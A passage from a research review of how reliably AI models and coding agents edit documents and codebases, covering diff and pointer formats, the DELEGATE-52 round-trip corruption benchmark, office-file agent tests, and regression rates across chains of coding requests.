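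Cheng and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between text anchors and complete code to fragmentation. A diff can begin in the middle of one loop and end in the middle of the next, while models learn mostly from complete, well-formed code. Their two structure-aware formats, BlockDiff and FuncDiff, therefore expand every change to a natural unit of code. Raising the transport rate means rewriting the "if" line and the "return" below it in BlockDiff, or the whole function in FuncDiff. If the unit's text appears more than once in the file, the format adds neighbouring code until the passage is unique. The harness then only has to search for text, as it does for a search-and-replace block.

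They also trained models to write either a structured diff or the complete code, whichever was shorter for the task. On 80 tasks with more than 300 tokens of code, a model that chose between FuncDiff and complete code wrote 26% fewer tokens than one that always wrote complete code, and solved slightly more tasks (40.7% compared with 39.8%).

These results apply to models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters and to short programs. A model has few chances to make a mistake when copying 300 tokens, so the high score for complete code is weak evidence of how well a model would copy a document of 20,000 tokens. Larger models may also handle the formats better. In Soni, Ghosh and colleagues' *SWE-Tester* (2026), training on search-and-replace edits raised the share of tasks where an 8-billion-parameter model's edits applied cleanly from 18% to 85%. A 32-billion-parameter model was already at 85% before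 the training and stayed there.

Edits that locate code by name can also be made safer. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) has agents identify code by file, class and function together, so they can tell apart two functions called `rate` in different classes. Its tool also rejects any edit that would leave the file with invalid syntax. For three of the more capable models, failed edits per task fell by 76% to 88%, and the share of tasks solved rose by 1.2 to 5.0 percentage points.

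The smallest GPT-5 model made 20% more failed edits with this tool but solved 40.4% of the tasks instead of 19.6%, mainly because it stopped without submitting anything far less often. A failed edit is therefore not always a bad sign. The syntax check would still accept the damaged tax program above, because it is valid Python.

### Pointing to text instead of rewriting it

Even a small patch usually repeats some text that should stay the same. To rename a category in a ledger row, for example, a model may quote the old row and then write the new one, including the amount. The harness checks the old row against the file but has nothing to check the new row against, so it can miss a changed digit in the amount.

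Pointer-based editing avoids this by having the model give the location of the text to keep. In Liu's version, the model outputs a list of instructions, each of which either copies a range of lines from the original or inserts new text. For the tax program, the model would copy lines 1 to 4, insert `return 0.12`, and copy line 6. An ordinary program then assembles the file, copying the original lines exactly, so the model never has to predict their contents.

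Liu tested the method on 482 edits to short documents and programs. When he worked out the instructions from the known correct results, applying them rebuilt all 482 files exactly. Depending on the collection, between 74% and 98% of the tokens in the correct files could come from copied lines.

The risk is now in the line numbers. When Liu randomly moved the ends of the copied ranges by at most one line, only 15.5% of the files came out right. In the ledger, copying rows 1 to 210 instead of 1 to 211 would delete a payment without changing a digit anywhere else. A row count would reveal the missing row, which makes it easier to detect than a changed digit, but the harness would raise no error by itself. Liu also used a few hundred examples to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose the ranges. After training, it fixed 12% to 17% of a small set of Python bugs exactly, up from none.

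Robinson built the pointers into the model. When an edit needs a location, an added component scores the earlier positions in the text and picks one, so the model doesn't have to write the address as digits. To correct "She walk to school", the model chooses "replace", points to "walk", and writes "walks". It can also insert, delete, copy and move text. Text outside the selected passages stays unchanged.

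Robinson trained models from scratch, with up to 1.389 billion parameters and a limit of 2,048 tokens, and had them repair deliberately damaged passages. The largest model wrote valid instructions 90.5% of the time but restored the original passage exactly only 5.3% of the time. Giving one of the models the correct locations raised its exact-restoration rate only to 7.3%, so choosing the right words was a bigger obstacle than finding the right place. Models that wrote addresses as ordinary numbers produced no valid instructions under the same training, though he doesn't take this to show that such patches fail in general.

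After further training on grammar, the model changed 1,137 of 5,000 sentences. Another model, GPT-5 Mini, rated 619 of the changed sentences as better and 382 as worse. The trained model also changed 3.5% of 5,000 sentences that were already correct. Pointers protected the text outside each edit but didn't stop the model from making unnecessary edits.

Both systems are far smaller than commercial models, and neither was tested on long documents or large codebases. The guarantee for copied text doesn't depend on model size, but there is no evidence yet of how reliably a large model would choose the ranges.

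### What no format can prevent

If the agent writes 0.21 instead of 0.12 in the tax program, every format puts the wrong rate on the right line. The anchor is unique and the old text matches, so the harness accepts the edit. Edits that applied cleanly were also often wrong when Soni and colleagues asked models to add tests that reproduce a reported bug. One trained model's edits applied cleanly for 91% of the tasks, but it produced a working set of tests for only 8%.

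Unrequested improvements go unnoticed in the same way, so several of the agents in *Harness Engineering* have written instructions against them. Claude Code's instructions include "Don't add features, refactor code, or make 'improvements' beyond what was asked". Nothing enforces these instructions, and the newest instructions for OpenAI's Codex no longer contain such a rule.

A format also can't add an edit that the model never made. *LEDGER* (2026), a study of a system for editing long documents, includes 200 test cases in which a change to one passage affects others that refer to it. For example, changing a figure's caption can make every paragraph that discusses the figure wrong. Kim and colleagues' tool can miss the related edits that a code change requires, because it examines one file at a time and doesn't track which functions in other files depend on the one it changes.

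## What happens to a document after many edits?

Most people edit a document more than once. The owner of the ledger might rename a category this week, add receipts next week and convert the foreign payments after that, starting each new edit from the file the model last returned.

To measure how damage builds up over such a series, a researcher needs to know what the file should look like after each edit. Writing the right answers by hand for thousands of edits would be very expensive. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) avoided this with a benchmark, DELEGATE-52, that asks models to undo their own edits.

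### Undoing every edit

One of the test files is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. In the first edit, the model has to split the ledger into one file for each expense category. In the second, it has to merge those files back into one ledger in date order. If the model does both correctly, it ends up with the original ledger, which therefore serves as the answer key. This pair of edits is called a round trip.

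A scoring program computes sim(s, ŝ), where s is the original document and ŝ is the one that comes back after a round trip. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when nothing survives. A correct round trip restores the original document, so another can follow with a different pair of instructions, such as converting every amount to euros and back. Ten round trips make 20 edits, or "interactions". The final score compares the last document with the first.

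Each edit takes place in a new session. The model receives the current files and one instruction, with no record of earlier edits and no hint that it will later have to reverse this one.

The benchmark has 310 of these set-ups in 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, subtitles, crystallography and weaving patterns. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, 5 to 10 pairs of instructions, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractor files, which cover a related topic but are not needed for the task. The distractor files for Hack Club include the organisation's reimbursement policy. Most set-ups have fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so some pairs come up more than once in a run.

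### Scoring meaning instead of spelling

Changing "200 g" of butter to "0.2 kg" in a recipe preserves its meaning, but changing it to "800 g" ruins the recipe by altering a single character. To compare meaning rather than characters, Laban and colleagues wrote a parser for each field, a program that converts the document into structured data. The recipe parser extracts the ingredients with their quantities, the steps and the tips. The scoring program then compares two recipes part by part, ignoring the order of the ingredients. Ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and tips for 20%.

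The researchers checked each scoring program by deleting parts of documents. If K of a document's N parts were missing, the score could be no higher than 1 − K/N. For example, a ledger missing a quarter of its entries could score at most 0.75.

They also tested whether a general-purpose measure would have worked as well as the parsers. They rescored 9,851 documents with eight such measures, including character overlap, numerical summaries of meaning and language models acting as judges. GPT 5.4 as a judge agreed most closely with the parsers. The correlation between their scores was 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement, but only 0.47 among documents of roughly the right length. Measures based on characters penalised harmless changes, while the judges tended to give high marks to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. A user who asks a second model whether a file still looks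 right may be misled in the same way.

This comparison treats the parsers' scores as the truth, so some of the disagreement may come from flaws in the parsers.

### How much the models kept

The researchers tested 19 models. The table shows the average score of six of them and the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by ten points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large drop |
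|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

On average, the similarity score fell by about a quarter for the three best models and by about half across all 19. One wrong quantity can lower the score by more than that quantity's share of the text, so a score of 75% doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong.

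Most models did little damage to Python programs. In that field, 17 of the 19 models still scored at least 98% after 20 edits, the level at which the researchers call a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields, and no other model reached it in more.

In a separate set of single round trips, GPT 5.2 averaged 97.3% in science and engineering, 91.5% on structured records such as ledgers, and 89.9% on everyday documents. Each field has its own scoring program, so some of the gap may come from differences in how strict the programs are.

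In DELEGATE-52, GPT 5.2 also lost slightly less on documents with a lot of repeated wording than on varied prose. Wen and colleagues found that repetition makes text harder to copy, which seems to conflict with this result, but their strings were far more repetitive than most real files.

The newest GPT model in the study, GPT 5.4, dates from March 2026. It kept 71.5%, whereas a version of GPT-4o from November 2024 kept 14.7%. Given that rate of progress, models released since March 2026 may do considerably better.

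### Does the damage compound?

Later round trips destroyed, on average, a smaller proportion of what was left than the first did for both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% after one round trip and 71.5% after ten. If every round trip had destroyed the same proportion as the first, it would have kept 0.943¹⁰, or 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 80.9% after ten, while the same calculation predicts 72%.

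The loss per round trip shrank as the runs went on, but it didn't stop. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first round trip, 2.6 in the fifth and 0.6 in the tenth. In longer runs, it scored 72.9% after 20 edits, 66.2% after 50 and 58.7% after 100, and none of the four models in that test levelled off.

One reason is that tasks repeat. In another test, GPT 5.4 kept 87.1% after following the same pair of instructions ten times in a row, but only 66.9% after cycling through different tasks on the same documents. Once a task has damaged the parts of a document that are vulnerable to it, repeating the task may do little further damage. The researchers suspect that the losses would have been greater if all ten tasks had been different. An owner who asks for 20 different edits could therefore lose more than the main results suggest.

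Averaging over many documents also flattens the curve. Suppose half of all documents never lose anything, while the other half lose 11.4% of what remains in each round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3%, the same as GPT 5.4's. After ten it is 65%, compared with 56% if every document lost 5.7% of what remained each time. The benchmark does mix Python programs that hardly change with documents that lose a great deal, so a flatter average doesn't mean that a fragile document has become safer to edit.

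The researchers similarly claim that document size and the number of edits "compound multiplicatively". They tested GPT 5.4 in five fields, without distractor files. After 20 edits, documents of about 1,000 tokens scored 91.4% and those of about 10,000 tokens scored 59.9%. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by 0.7 points after one round trip and by 3.6 points after ten. The penalty for length therefore grew about fivefold while the number of edits grew tenfold.

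Distractor files had little effect at first. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip, but by 6.3 points after ten. The four models in this test ended between 2.8 and 8.4 points higher without them. Uploading only the files an edit needs is an easy precaution.

### A few large failures

Most individual runs lose points in sudden, large drops, even though the average score appears to decline steadily. Laban and colleagues defined a critical failure as a drop of at least ten points in one round trip. These failures accounted for 81% of GPT 5.4's losses and between 83% and 97% of every other model's.

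Across all runs, critical failures lowered GPT 5.4's score by an average of 26.4 points, and smaller losses lowered it by 6.3. Together these exceed the final loss of 28.5 points because some later round trips raised the score again. Only 55% of the runs had a critical failure during the 20 edits, so those runs must have lost about 48 points each, on average, to critical failures.

A ten-point drop in score is more likely to come from a mistake in reorganising the document, such as leaving out one file when merging six, than from a single miscopied digit. Tasks that involved splitting, merging or classifying scored lower than those that only changed pieces of text. But the correlations were no stronger than 0.08, so each of these task types explains less than 1% of the variation in scores. Nobody can yet predict from the request alone which edit will go badly wrong.

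Early success is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to use. In 86% of runs, GPT 5.4 completed the first round trip without a critical failure, so a user who tried it once would usually be satisfied. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but ended 16 points apart.

Whether the owner would notice a large loss depends on if content is missing or wrong. For 38 of the fields, the researchers counted elements such as ledger entries before and after each round trip. Suppose a ledger of 400 entries comes back with 380 and a score of 80%. The 20 missing entries account for 5 of the 20 lost points, and the researchers would attribute the other 15 to corruption, meaning entries that are present but wrong.

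Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for the two weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude 4.6 models. The difference was smaller in a second analysis, which labelled individual failures by type, where deletion's share ranged from 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 43% for GPT-4o. The first method can also mistake deletion for corruption, because a model that drops ten entries and invents ten others leaves the count unchanged. In both analyses, though, deletion made up a smaller share of the loss for stronger models. Stronger models' errors are therefore harder to spot, since counting rows doesn't reveal altered entries.

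### Why simple tools made the results worse

In the main test, the models had no tools and wrote out the edited files in full. The researchers then gave four GPT models a basic harness that let them read, write and delete files and run Python code. After 20 edits, all four scored lower with the harness than without it, by about 6 points on average. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, and GPT 4.1 from 49.5% to 40.4%.

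In many cases, the models still rewrote whole files. A tool that changes only the relevant lines would have spared them from copying the rest, but the harness had no search-and-replace command, and its writing tool replaced the entire file. The models could have made smaller changes through Python, but the researchers had deliberately left out tasks that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet. GPT 4.1 used only the writing tool in 75% of tasks and only Python in 10%. For GPT 5.4, the figures were 49% and 45%.

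With tools, the models also processed two to five times as many input tokens as they did without them, and made 8 to 12 tool calls per task on average. The harness let them leave most of the distractor files unopened, but Laban and colleagues think the longer input reduced accuracy by more than this helped.

For GPT 5.4, the whole gap between working with and without tools appeared in the first round trip, when it scored 89.2% with tools and 94.3% without. Over the later round trips, it kept about three quarters of that first score in both cases. GPT 4.1 also deteriorated faster with tools, keeping 48% of its first score, compared with 56% without them.

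The experiment provides little evidence about agents that can apply patches. *PatchWrite* (2026), a study of editing scientific manuscripts, weakly suggests that they would do better. It compared bounded edits with rewritten sections, and readers preferred the bounded edit in all 16 pairs in which the facts had to stay the same.

### What the scores leave out

All three researchers work at Microsoft, which later published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. In it, Microsoft describes the benchmark as a stress test and its harness as simplified and not representative of commercial products. It reports a loss of roughly 19% to 34% for the strongest models, and below 1% on average for Python. It also notes that the measure of corruption doesn't cover task completion or user satisfaction. Microsoft says current products can reduce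 such errors with repeated checks and specialised tools, but gives no figures for the reduction.

The score also covers only the round trip as a whole, so if an entry disappears from the Hack Club ledger, nobody can tell from the score whether the model lost it while splitting the file or while merging the pieces. A high score doesn't prove that the split was good either, because a careless split may be easy to reverse.

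The researchers used GPT 5.4 to check 12,409 individual edits for signs of such shortcuts. The models attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of the edits, and only part in 16.7%. A partial edit is probably easier to undo, so the scores may slightly overstate what the models can do.

In other ways, the test is harsher than everyday use. Its tasks tend to transform much of the document, whereas renaming "Travel" affects 31 of the ledger's 1,600 cells. Some of the loss must come from getting the requested change wrong, and the score doesn't separate this from damage to content outside the request. The results therefore don't show that 20 small corrections to a contract would destroy a quarter of it. But many real documents are longer than 5,000 tokens, and longer documents lost more in the test.

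### Newer agents and office files

More recent evidence comes from tests of single requests. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, tested three agents on 170 tasks with Excel, PowerPoint and Word files. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, with a model labelled gpt-6-sol, and the assistants WorkBuddy and Doubao. The results date from September 2026.

In one task from the benchmark OfficeEditBench, an agent must correct California's January electricity total in a workbook and update a chart and the conclusions that depend on it, without changing the raw records or the data for other states and months. An agent passes only if it makes every required change and leaves all protected content intact. The table shows the pass rates.

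| Agent | Easy: one local edit | Medium: edits with business context | Hard: three linked files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 84% | 63% | 0% |
| WorkBuddy | 86% | 53% | 0% |
| Doubao | 58% | 50% | 0% |

Codex made the requested change correctly in all 50 easy tasks but failed eight of them because a hidden sheet in the workbook had become visible. Nobody had asked for that change, and although the workbook may still be usable, someone who forwards it might reveal the sheet by accident.

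Some errors do no harm until a later edit. In a medium task, a workbook from WorkBuddy showed the right number but failed a check that the number would update when the source data changed. According to the person who ran the test, the agent had replaced an AVERAGE formula with a fixed value. Comparing the displayed figures would not reveal the error, which would appear only when someone updated the data and the average stayed the same.

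In another task, WorkBuddy changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as asked, but dropped the condition that the invoice had to be compliant. It also failed a task about flight delays. It changed the rule so that a flight 15 minutes late counted as delayed, but left such a flight marked as on time elsewhere in the document.

Despite the zeros in the last column, the agents delivered a complete set of readable files in 92% to 100% of the hard tasks and earned average partial scores of 44 to 51 out of 100. One failed check fails the whole task, and some checks were too strict. One rejected the exact electricity figure because the answer key contained a rounded version. Wu and Wu have not compared the verdicts with human judgements, and the 50 hard tasks reuse only four business scenarios. The agents also didn't all work under the same conditions, so the table is a poor guide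 to which one is best.

Other tests suggest that several connected edits are harder than one. *WordEval* (2026) tested eight agent systems on Word documents, and even the strongest scored lower when it had to coordinate several edits in the same document. *DocOps* (2026) found that performance fell substantially as tasks required agents to track more steps and preserve more of a file's structure. In *WordInferBench* (2026), agents sometimes changed other parts of a Word document even when the instruction named a specific target. The best system passed 40.7% of the tasks in which it had to work out from the rest of the document how to make the edit.

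To avoid missed dependencies, the system in *LEDGER* maps the document before any edit. The map records explicit references such as "Figure 3", implied ones such as "this result", the section each passage belongs to, and which passages cover related topics. For each edit, the system gives the model the target passage and the passages connected to it. It then checks that references still point to something that exists and that terms still match.

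Across 1,900 test cases and six models, the share of edits that met all the criteria rose from 41% with the comparison method to 78% with the method being tested. The average consistency score, which covers cross-references and structure, rose from 57% to 76%. Part of the improvement comes from the comparison method's setup, in which the models read the whole document but changed only the target section, so they couldn't repair references elsewhere. Neither method rewrote the whole document, so the results don't measure copying errors.

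In 160 of the test cases, the model made three to five edits that depended on one another. The system scored 86% for consistency on these, but only 54% when it had to move or renumber sections.

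## What happens to a codebase after many edits?

Laban and colleagues' round trips left Python programs almost undamaged, but a real project doesn't return to where it started. Each request adds behaviour that later code relies on, so one regression can affect every edit that follows. Because code can be run after every edit, researchers can see which request broke it.

### How often a single change breaks something

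*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) gave seven coding agents 199 tasks on Scorch, a library of about 11,000 lines that turns calculations on large arrays of numbers into fast programs. All but five tasks asked for a new feature. Scorch comes with 160 to 280 tests, depending on the version. Most of them run an operation on random numbers and compare the output with a trusted result, usually from PyTorch, a widely used library that does the same calculations with different code. The table shows how many of the agents' patches broke at least one existing test, and how many passed both the existing tests and any that the agent added.

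| Model | Broke an existing test | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.1% | 42.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.1% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 28.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.7% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.6% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.2% | 22.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 broke existing tests much less often than the version before it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed slightly more tasks than GPT-5.3-Codex but broke existing tests more often, so a model can get better at adding features while getting worse at preserving existing behavior. In 19 of GPT-5.5's 82 failures, every test the agent had written passed and only older tests failed.

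These rates may be unusually high because the task descriptions told the agents not to run the test suite. Many features in Scorch share layers of code, so one mistake in those layers can break many operations at once. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released several stronger models since.

SWE-Maintain, the benchmark by Pan and colleagues, gives a second estimate from 50 Python projects. Each of its 100 episodes consists of three changes that developers made, in their original order. In one of its two settings, the agent makes the second or third change to the developers' code, which passes all the tests for the earlier changes, so if one of those tests fails afterwards, the agent's edit caused the failure.

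In this setting, four agent programs, each running two models, solved 43% to 56% of the tasks when judged only by the tests for the new change. But 20% to 31% of these solutions broke a hidden test for an earlier change.

### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) studies how failures build up when an agent works on its own code. It follows ten models through 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects.

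To build a chain, the researchers worked through a project's history from the oldest change onwards and divided it into steps that changed both the program and its tests. They turned a step into a request if its new tests failed before the developers' change and passed after it. A language model then wrote a description of the required behaviour from the new tests, without seeing the developers' solution. The researchers then replayed the developers' changes and kept only the chains in which every test passed at all 20 steps.

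The agent receives each request in a new conversation, with the files as they stood after the previous request. It isn't told how it did or that the requests form a chain. After each request, a separate program runs the project's original tests and the hidden tests for every request so far. It skips tests that check behaviour the developers later changed. The agent then receives the next request, whatever the results.

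The table shows six of the ten models. Each model attempted every chain eight times, and the last three columns are averages over those attempts. The first column covers only the first attempt.

| Model | Requests completed | Chains working at the end | Chains that never failed | Chains with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
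| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0% | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

Averaged over all ten models, 51% of chains passed every test at the end, and about 40% did so without any earlier failure. Four of the models also ran 58 of the chains in three other harnesses, and none of the four completed more chains there than in the original harness.

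### How small failure rates add up

The first two columns can look inconsistent because Cuadron and Gupta count a request as incomplete while any earlier failure remains. One mistake at request 5 can therefore count against the 15 requests that follow. If Claude Opus 5.5 instead failed 16% of requests independently, only 0.84²⁰, or 3%, of its chains would get through all 20 without a failure.

The rate that compounds is the first-failure rate h, the chance that a request causes a failure in a chain that has had none so far. If h is constant, the chance that a chain is still clean after k requests is (1 − h)ᵏ, as with copied tokens. On the first attempts, h was about 2.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 6% for Claude Opus 4.8. The table compares the formula with the observed share of clean chains.

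| After | Opus 5.5, formula | Opus 5.5, measured | Opus 4.8, formula | Opus 4.8, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 requests | 86.8% | 90.7% | 73.2% | 73.6% |
| 10 requests | 75.4% | 75.4% | 53.6% | 52.5% |
| 15 requests | 65.4% | 66.4% | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| 20 requests | 56.8% | 55.7% | 28.7% | 27.5% |

The agreement in the last row is weaker evidence of a constant rate than it looks, because h comes from the same chains. A rate of 1% for the first ten requests and 5% for the next ten would leave 54% of chains clean, as would a constant 3%. The rows in between are a better test, and the formula also fits them well for these two models. It fits GPT-6 Astra less well, because that model's rate doubled from 3.3% in the first five requests to 6.7% in the last five.

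No model had a lower failure rate in the last five requests than in the first five. This is a little surprising, because the hardest chains should drop out early and leave the easier ones. The chains do differ greatly in difficulty, since all ten models completed 46 of them on the first attempt and no model completed another 44. The risk of failure within a given chain therefore probably rises as the work goes on, either because later requests are harder or because the code has become harder to change.

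At a first-failure rate of 2.8% per request, half of all chains would fail by about the 25th request. To keep 90% of chains free of failures over 20 requests, a model would need a rate of about 0.5%, less than a fifth of the best model's.

The share of chains that work at the end doesn't follow this formula, because the agent can repair earlier damage while handling a later request. If S is the share of chains that never failed, and r is the share of the others that the agent later repaired, then about S + (1 − S)r of the chains work at the end. On Claude Opus 5.5's first attempts, S was 55.7%. Another 123 chains broke at some point, and 36 of those were working again after request 20, so r was 29%. These values give 69%, while the measured share of chains working at the end was 66.8%. The measured share is lower partly because a few chains failed at the end on tests that had never passed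 in the grader's set-up.

Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in the ten models' first attempts, only 27% ever passed again, usually within one or two requests. Nobody told the agents about the failures, so an agent fixed one only if it noticed it or rewrote the faulty code for another reason.

### What goes wrong first

The hidden tests show whether an agent's first failure in a chain was a missed request, a regression, or both. Only the tests for the new request failed in 55.6% of cases, only older tests failed in 38.5%, and both kinds failed in 5.9%. A grader that ran only the new tests would therefore have accepted more than a third of the submissions in which a chain first went wrong.

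Cuadron and Gupta also had GPT-5.6 label the cause of each failure. Regression was the most common cause of first failures, at 44%, followed by leaving out part of the request and using the wrong logic, at 11% each. Regressions made up only 19% of later failures.

Agents mostly broke behaviour they had added themselves. Of the 731 first failures that included a regression, 624 broke a test from an earlier request in the same chain. The most recent request with a broken test was typically three requests back, and in about a third of the 731 cases it was five or more back.

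In one chain, GPT-5.6 undid its own work one request later. The project was cleo, a Python library for building programs that people control by typing commands. In request 8, GPT-5.6 had to add three decorators, which are lines that a programmer writes above a function to change how the program treats it. One registered the function as a command, another gave the command an argument, and the third gave it an option. If a programmer used either of the last two alone, it also had to register the command. GPT-5.6 implemented all of this correctly.

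Request 9 was for a way to combine all three decorators on one function, and didn't specify what should happen when one was used alone. GPT-5.6 no longer had the earlier conversation, but it searched the project's history for behaviour it might need to preserve. It found that the latest commit had added the decorators, and wrote, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It then rewrote two of them so that they only stored information for the third to use.

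The combined form worked, the 41 visible tests for that part of the program passed, and GPT-5.6 reported that the work was complete. The hidden test for request 9 also passed. But two tests from request 8 now failed because a decorator used alone no longer registered anything. Both tests kept failing for the rest of the chain.

The researchers chose this case for its clarity, not at random. The wording of request 9 may also have misled the agent, since "the command decorator finalizes registration" could mean that the other two should stop doing so. On their first attempts, five of the ten models kept the old behaviour, and the other five broke the same two tests. GPT-5.6 did look for something to preserve, but it considered the code's age rather than whether anyone might depend on it.

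### Bad code or undetected mistakes?

Later requests might go wrong because agents write badly organised code that is hard to build on, or because the code contains mistakes that nobody has caught. The first problem calls for better programming, and the second for better checks.

Pan and colleagues separated the two by running every later task a second time, starting from the agent's own earlier changes instead of the developers'. The task, agent program, model and hidden tests stayed the same. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 percentage points, which is a rough measure of how much they vary by chance.

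The table covers ten combinations of agent program and model, and splits the pairs by the state of the agent's own code at the start. A task counts as solved only if the new change works and all earlier tests still pass.

| Agent's own code at the start | Pairs of runs | Solved from developers' code | Solved from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
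| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Agents that started from their own working code did about as well as those that started from the developers' code. If their code already failed an earlier test, they almost never ended with everything working. Part of that gap comes from how success is defined, because an old failure counts against every later task until someone repairs it. Even judged on the new task alone, agents did 7.6 points worse on code that already failed an earlier test.

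In unidiff, a Python library that reads patches, an agent's mistake in one task led to a failure in the next. The agent first had to add a function that accepted a patch as a single piece of text. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, so it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to add similar support in another part of the library. The agent found its earlier method, copied it, and failed again for the same reason. When the same agent started the second task from the developers' code instead of its own, it solved the task.

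Much of the inherited failure in SWE-Maintain is unfinished work, though, rather than damage to code that used to work. Agents solved only about 43% of the first tasks on average. In 28% of the cases where the starting code was already failing, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task.

Cuadron and Gupta made a similar comparison with longer histories. They had each model retry the early requests until its code passed every test, then gave it the next request both on that code and on the developers' code. Across eleven models, a model's success on its own code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher than on the developers' code, and was 1 point lower on average. Three models did 3 to 4 points worse on their own code, more than chance would easily explain, so working from agent-written code slightly reduced success for some models even when that code had passed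 every test.

Undetected mistakes do more harm to later edits. When Kimi K3 continued from code in which it had missed a request, it failed the next request 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the same requests on the developers' code. GPT-6 Astra failed 28.5% of the time after its own missed requests and 13.5% on the developers' code. For Claude Fable 5, the rates were 21.8% and 13.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

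The gap also appeared when the next request didn't involve the code for the missed one, so reusing faulty code, as the agent did in unidiff, can't fully explain it. One outside message saying that a request had failed recovered part of the loss, but the agents found few of the mistakes through their own tests and reviews.

### How far that conclusion holds

Both comparisons use agent-written code that passes, and agents produce such code more often on easy tasks. Pan and colleagues could make their comparison in only a third of their pairs. Each pair uses the same task, so the comparison is fair for those tasks. It provides little evidence about harder tasks, where an agent might write code that passes but is difficult to extend.

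Cuadron and Gupta also removed 14 chains after seeing the results. In each, a model failed a hidden test when starting from its own code but passed it when starting from the developers' code. They concluded that the test depended on how the developers happened to write an earlier step, not on anything in the request. They may well be right, but the same pattern could appear if agent-written code really was a worse starting point, so the removals may have made the agents' code look slightly better than it was.

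One of Pan and colleagues' examples counts against their conclusion. A library that reads schedules used `xrange`, a function that exists in Python 2 but not in Python 3. The developers added a definition that made the name work throughout the file. An agent given the same task changed only the places the task needed. Its version passed the tests for that task and the next one, but failed 8 of 10 tests during a later, unrelated task, when new code from the project's history used `xrange`.

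The clash is partly a product of the experiment, because the developers wrote that later code to fit their own version. An agent working alone might never have used the missing name. But people and agents often work on the same project, where a narrow fix can cause problems later even if it passed every test at the time.

Pan and colleagues looked for signs of poor code more directly by measuring six properties of each earlier change, including its size, its complexity and how much other code depended on it. None of them predicted when an agent would do worse on its own working code, but there were only 36 such cases, enough to rule out only a strong effect.

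The projects are also small. A typical chain in BOBA starts with about 1,200 lines of code, and the median project in SWE-Maintain has about 1,700. A model can read all of that at once. In a program of a million lines, it would read only a fraction of the code that depends on its change, so regressions would probably be more common. All the projects are in Python. In a language like Java, the compiler would catch some of these mistakes before the program ran.

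Poor organisation may also take longer to cause trouble than these experiments lasted. Cuadron and Gupta tested five models after 14 requests, and the agent's code ranged from 3.3 points worse than the developers' to 2.8 points better, with no clear sign of a growing disadvantage. But the uncertainty for each model was several points either way, and real projects go through thousands of changes.

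Nearly all the code was public before the models' training ended. Three of the Claude models, given the start of a passage from these projects, reproduced the rest almost word for word in 14% to 19% of cases. They didn't complete measurably more chains in the projects whose code they could reproduce, though the data can't rule out a moderate advantage.

Some of the failures may be due to the benchmark rather than the agents. Models wrote BOBA's requests from the hidden tests, so a test can require something that the request left out. GPT-5.6 flagged a possible fault in the benchmark in 24% of first failures. A second model, Claude Fable 5.1, re-ran 1,733 failures that GPT-5.6 had attributed to the benchmark or left without a label. It attributed 795 of them to the test, or 17% of all 4,787 failures in the study. No human has yet checked these labels, and in an earlier trial two models chose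 the same label only 55% of the time. In nearly all of the disputed cases, another model or attempt had passed the same request, so the tests were at least possible to pass.

If a sixth of first failures were unfair, Claude Opus 5.5's first-failure rate would fall from 2.8% to 2.3%, and its predicted share of clean chains would rise from 57% to about 62%. The correction could be larger for this model, because GPT-5.6 flagged the benchmark as possibly at fault in 40% of Opus 5.5's failures, compared with 24% of Claude Opus 4.8's. But even if 40% of Opus 5.5's first failures were unfair, more than a quarter of its chains would still fail at some point.

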